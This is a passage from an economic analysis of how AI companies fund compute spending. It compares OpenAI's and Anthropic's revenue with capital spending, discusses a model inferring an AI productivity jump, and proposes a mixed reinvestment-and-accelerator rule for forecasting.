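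OpenAI also raised its plans as its revenue grew. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion in compute spending up to 2030, and a July presentation raised that to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Its annualised revenue went from $25 billion in February to more than $40 billion in August, so revenue grew by about 60% and the plan by 43%. Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its cash burn forecast to $278 billion. The company evidently expected customers to pay for the whole increase, which is a kind of reinvestment, but of revenue it hadn't yet earned.

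Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has argued that the company's revenue and compute rise together, and both grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. This correlation doesn't show which rule holds, because revenue may have paid for compute, or investors may have paid for compute that then attracted customers. OpenAI's losses make the second explanation more likely, since its revenue fell short of its costs in every period for which figures exist.

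### Does spending wait for customers?

The best evidence that spending can outpace sales comes from the early years of the boom. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but capital spending by the five companies stayed at about $150 billion in 2023 before rising by $76 billion in 2024. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $2.1 billion a year. Firms can't have funded that increase from AI revenue, and sales that small would hardly have justified it unless firms expected much larger ones.

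The flat year in between may reflect construction time rather than companies waiting for evidence of demand. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the money would have gone out slowly even if managers had decided at once. Microsoft's accounts also run from July to June, and its spending rose from $28 billion to $44 billion in the year that began in July 2023, a few months after GPT-4's release.

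Meta's capital spending rose about three and a half times between 2024 and 2026, although it earns most of its money from advertising and had little AI revenue from outside customers in that period. Wachter and Wachter can explain much of Amazon's expected spending by its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. For Meta, they point to its stated intention to invest more alongside its Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its most advanced AI. Better AI may have improved Meta's advertising enough to pay for part of its capital spending.

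In November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, much of it arranged early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue spiked. If Anthropic had instead reinvested 60% of $9 billion a year, it would have needed more than nine years to accumulate $50 billion.

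The lenders were responding to more than new capabilities. Anthropic's revenue had grown ninefold during 2025, and lenders may have expected that growth to continue. You and Bye link the faster growth in 2026 to coding agents, which became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model late in 2025. The model's release and the evidence of customers' interest came so close together that we can't tell from the loans how much each influenced the lenders.

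The lenders were willing to commit before seeing results. They will release the money for the chips in about 16 stages, as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic doesn't have to reach a sales target at any stage. In 2025, Epoch AI had instead expected investors to wait to see what each expansion earned before funding the next.

Broadcom's guarantee also reduces the problem that Myers and Majluf identified. Lenders know less about Anthropic's prospects than Anthropic does, but they can judge Broadcom's long record. Google gives similar support to the project companies that borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the data centres. Such guarantees are limited because a supplier can only promise so much of its own money, and both suppliers would face claims in the same downturn.

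### How big a boom do investors expect?

Wachter and Wachter take investment as given and work out how much more productive AI would have to be to justify it. Each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before, so a firm expands until the next dollar earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. If AI becomes B times as productive, in the sense their model uses, firms want B times as much capital.

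They assume that the $155 billion of spending in 2022 only replaced equipment that wore out. With wear at 25% a year, the stock was then 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Over 2024 to 2027 they expect the five companies to spend $2,452 billion. Firms need part of this to enlarge the stock and the rest to replace worn-out equipment, once at the old size and three times at the new one:

2,452 = 620 × (B − 1) + 0.25 × 620 + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × B

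Solving this gives B = 2.69, so the companies are spending as if AI had recently become about 2.7 times as productive. That alone adds about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years. There is a one-in-four chance of both, which would make GDP 58 percentage points higher by 2030. The 50% figure is an assumption representing maximum uncertainty, not an estimate from the investment data. For the years after 2030, the paper uses share prices to infer a 4% yearly chance of another jump.

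The more useful result for forecasting spending is that the boom needn't involve full automation. A single jump that has already happened is enough to justify spending up to 2027. This may explain why firms spend far more than the reinvestment rule would allow, but far less than the planner in *GATE*, who anticipates full automation.

The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. The 2027 figure makes up 44% of the total, and no company has given formal guidance for that year. Counting only 2024 to 2026 gives a jump of about 2.0 instead of 2.7. But some of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI. If half of it was for other purposes and continued unchanged, the required jump rises to about 4.4.

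The jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle when calculated separately for each company. These companies compete for overlapping markets, and each may be counting on winning the same customers. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that such a race, or over-optimism, would make investment overstate what AI can earn. Investment would understate it if managers were cautious.

The paper also assumes that firms can finance whatever they want to build, so it can't test whether money limits them. If money does limit them, they want more capital than they have, and the jump they expect is larger than 2.7.

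Total spending grew by 51%, 69% and an expected 98% in three successive years. This acceleration fits a feedback loop better than a single jump, because a standard model of firms that find rapid expansion costly predicts that investment rises sharply after good news and then slows down. Wachter and Wachter leave the acceleration for further research. A loop in which growing revenue pays for more chips would produce it, as would a series of pleasant surprises about AI.

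Their figures also imply a revenue target. With wear at 25% and a required return of 15%, each dollar of new equipment must earn 40 cents a year after running costs. The model's stock of equipment grows by about $1,050 billion, so it would have to earn roughly $420 billion a year more than the old data centres did. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $105 billion a year in August 2026. If that kept tripling every year, it would reach about $450 billion by the end of 2027, before staff and running costs. On these assumptions, even continued rapid growth would only just satisfy investors, unless other AI products contributed a lot.

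### If investors stop

A defender of the reinvestment rule can accept most of this and reply that outside money only postpones the limit. Investors will fund AI firms ahead of revenue for a few years, but if the revenue doesn't follow, they will stop, and firms will again be limited to what they earn.

Investors do appear to favor companies with more revenue behind their spending. In April 2026, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had weakened demand for its shares. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* reports that OpenAI later raised $11 billion in the first part of a new funding round, at a lower valuation than it had sought. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, Anthropic, with higher sales and much smaller operating losses, received orders for nearly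 seven times as many shares as it offered, even though technology shares had fallen that week. However, part of the money came from interested parties, through a $26 billion private placement with chip makers and cloud companies that included $10 billion from Nvidia.

If investors left, the AI industry would immediately be short of money to maintain its chips. Adding up AI spending above the 2022 level, and subtracting wear at 25% a year, gives about $810 billion of AI capital at the end of 2026. Replacing what wears out would cost about $200 billion a year. Firms that reinvested 60% of $175 billion in revenue would have $105 billion, about half of what they needed. Revenue would have to reach about $340 billion a year before the industry could maintain its chips without investors. At the growth rates of the past three years, that would take well under a year, but investors are most likely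 to leave when growth has slowed.

A simple calculation based on the settled growth path shows roughly how long the benefit of outside money would last. Suppose investors have let firms build four times as much AI capital as revenue alone would support, the revenue elasticity is 0.5 and efficiency grows at 0.7 a year. When the investors leave, spending halves. Capital still grows, but at 0.23 a year instead of 0.70, and the fourfold lead shrinks to about 2.3-fold after a year and a half and 1.6-fold after three years. The extra chips initially put firms a year ahead of where they would have been, but three years later they are about four months ahead.

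The reply is therefore right about the distant future but less useful for nearer dates. If AI reached full automation while investors were still paying, or soon afterwards, firms would keep most of the year they had gained. They would also keep any algorithms they discovered with the extra chips, and the calculation ignores those algorithms. Investors can also keep paying for a long time. In July 2026, more than three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI still expected to use $278 billion of outside money. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies kept building far more fibre-optic capacity than customers would pay for, and that boom peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP. Wachter and Wachter expect AI spending to reach 2.4% in 2026.

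### A mixed rule

Forecasters could represent investors who pay for growth, and stop when it ends, by adding a term to the reinvestment rule:

I = sR + bR′

R′ is the yearly increase in AI revenue, and b is the outside money that investors provide for each dollar of that increase. If revenue grows at a steady rate g, spending is (s + bg)R, so firms can spend more than they earn while growth is fast. When growth stops, the bg term is zero and spending returns to sR, the reinvestment rule. Economists call this dependence on growth an accelerator.

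OpenAI's reported forecasts give a rough range for b. If the company spends all its revenue and investors cover the cash burn, investors provide $45 billion in 2026, when revenue rises by about $22 billion, and $40 billion in 2027, when it rises by $70 billion. That makes b about 2.0 in 2026 and 0.6 in 2027. For the whole industry, the next table compares the five companies' capital spending above its 2022 level with the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which You and Bye track from press reports.

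| Year | Extra capital spending | Revenue of the two laboratories at year's end | Spending per dollar of revenue | Spending per dollar of revenue added that year | Spending per dollar of revenue added the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $71 billion | $6.5 billion | 11 | 16 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | $226 billion | $30 billion | 7.5 | 9.6 | 3.0 by August 2026 |
| 2026 | $600 billion (forecast) | $105 billion (August) | 5.7 | 8.0 by August | – |

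The levels of spending per dollar of revenue are too high, because other companies sell AI too. The trend is more informative. Spending per dollar of revenue has fallen each year, which moves the industry towards the reinvestment rule. But a constant b doesn't fit, since spending per dollar of added revenue has also fallen.

Spending matches the following year's growth more closely, at up to three dollars for each dollar of revenue that arrives a year later. Investors may have predicted the growth correctly, or laboratories may have been so short of chips that they could sell whatever capacity investors built for them. Axios concluded in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. If the shortage explains the match, spending would stop matching growth once capacity caught up with demand.

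The mixed rule still improves forecasts, because the uncertainty about b has a limited effect on them. On the settled path, outside money works like a larger reinvestment share. With s at 0.6, a revenue elasticity of 0.5 and b between 0.6 and 2.0, the mixed rule eventually reaches every threshold of effective compute 8 to 15 months earlier than a strict reinvestment rule with the same s if efficiency grows at 1.4 a year, and 9 to 21 months earlier if it grows at 0.7.

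The rule leaves out spending that responds directly to a new capability, as capital spending seems to have done in 2024. It also makes spending very sensitive to a pause in growth. Suppose b is 2, and AI revenue rises from $80 billion to $100 billion in a year. Firms then spend $100 billion, of which investors provide $40 billion. If revenue stays at $100 billion the next year, investors provide nothing and spending falls to $60 billion. Long contracts such as Anthropic's would delay the fall, because the company would still owe most of the money.
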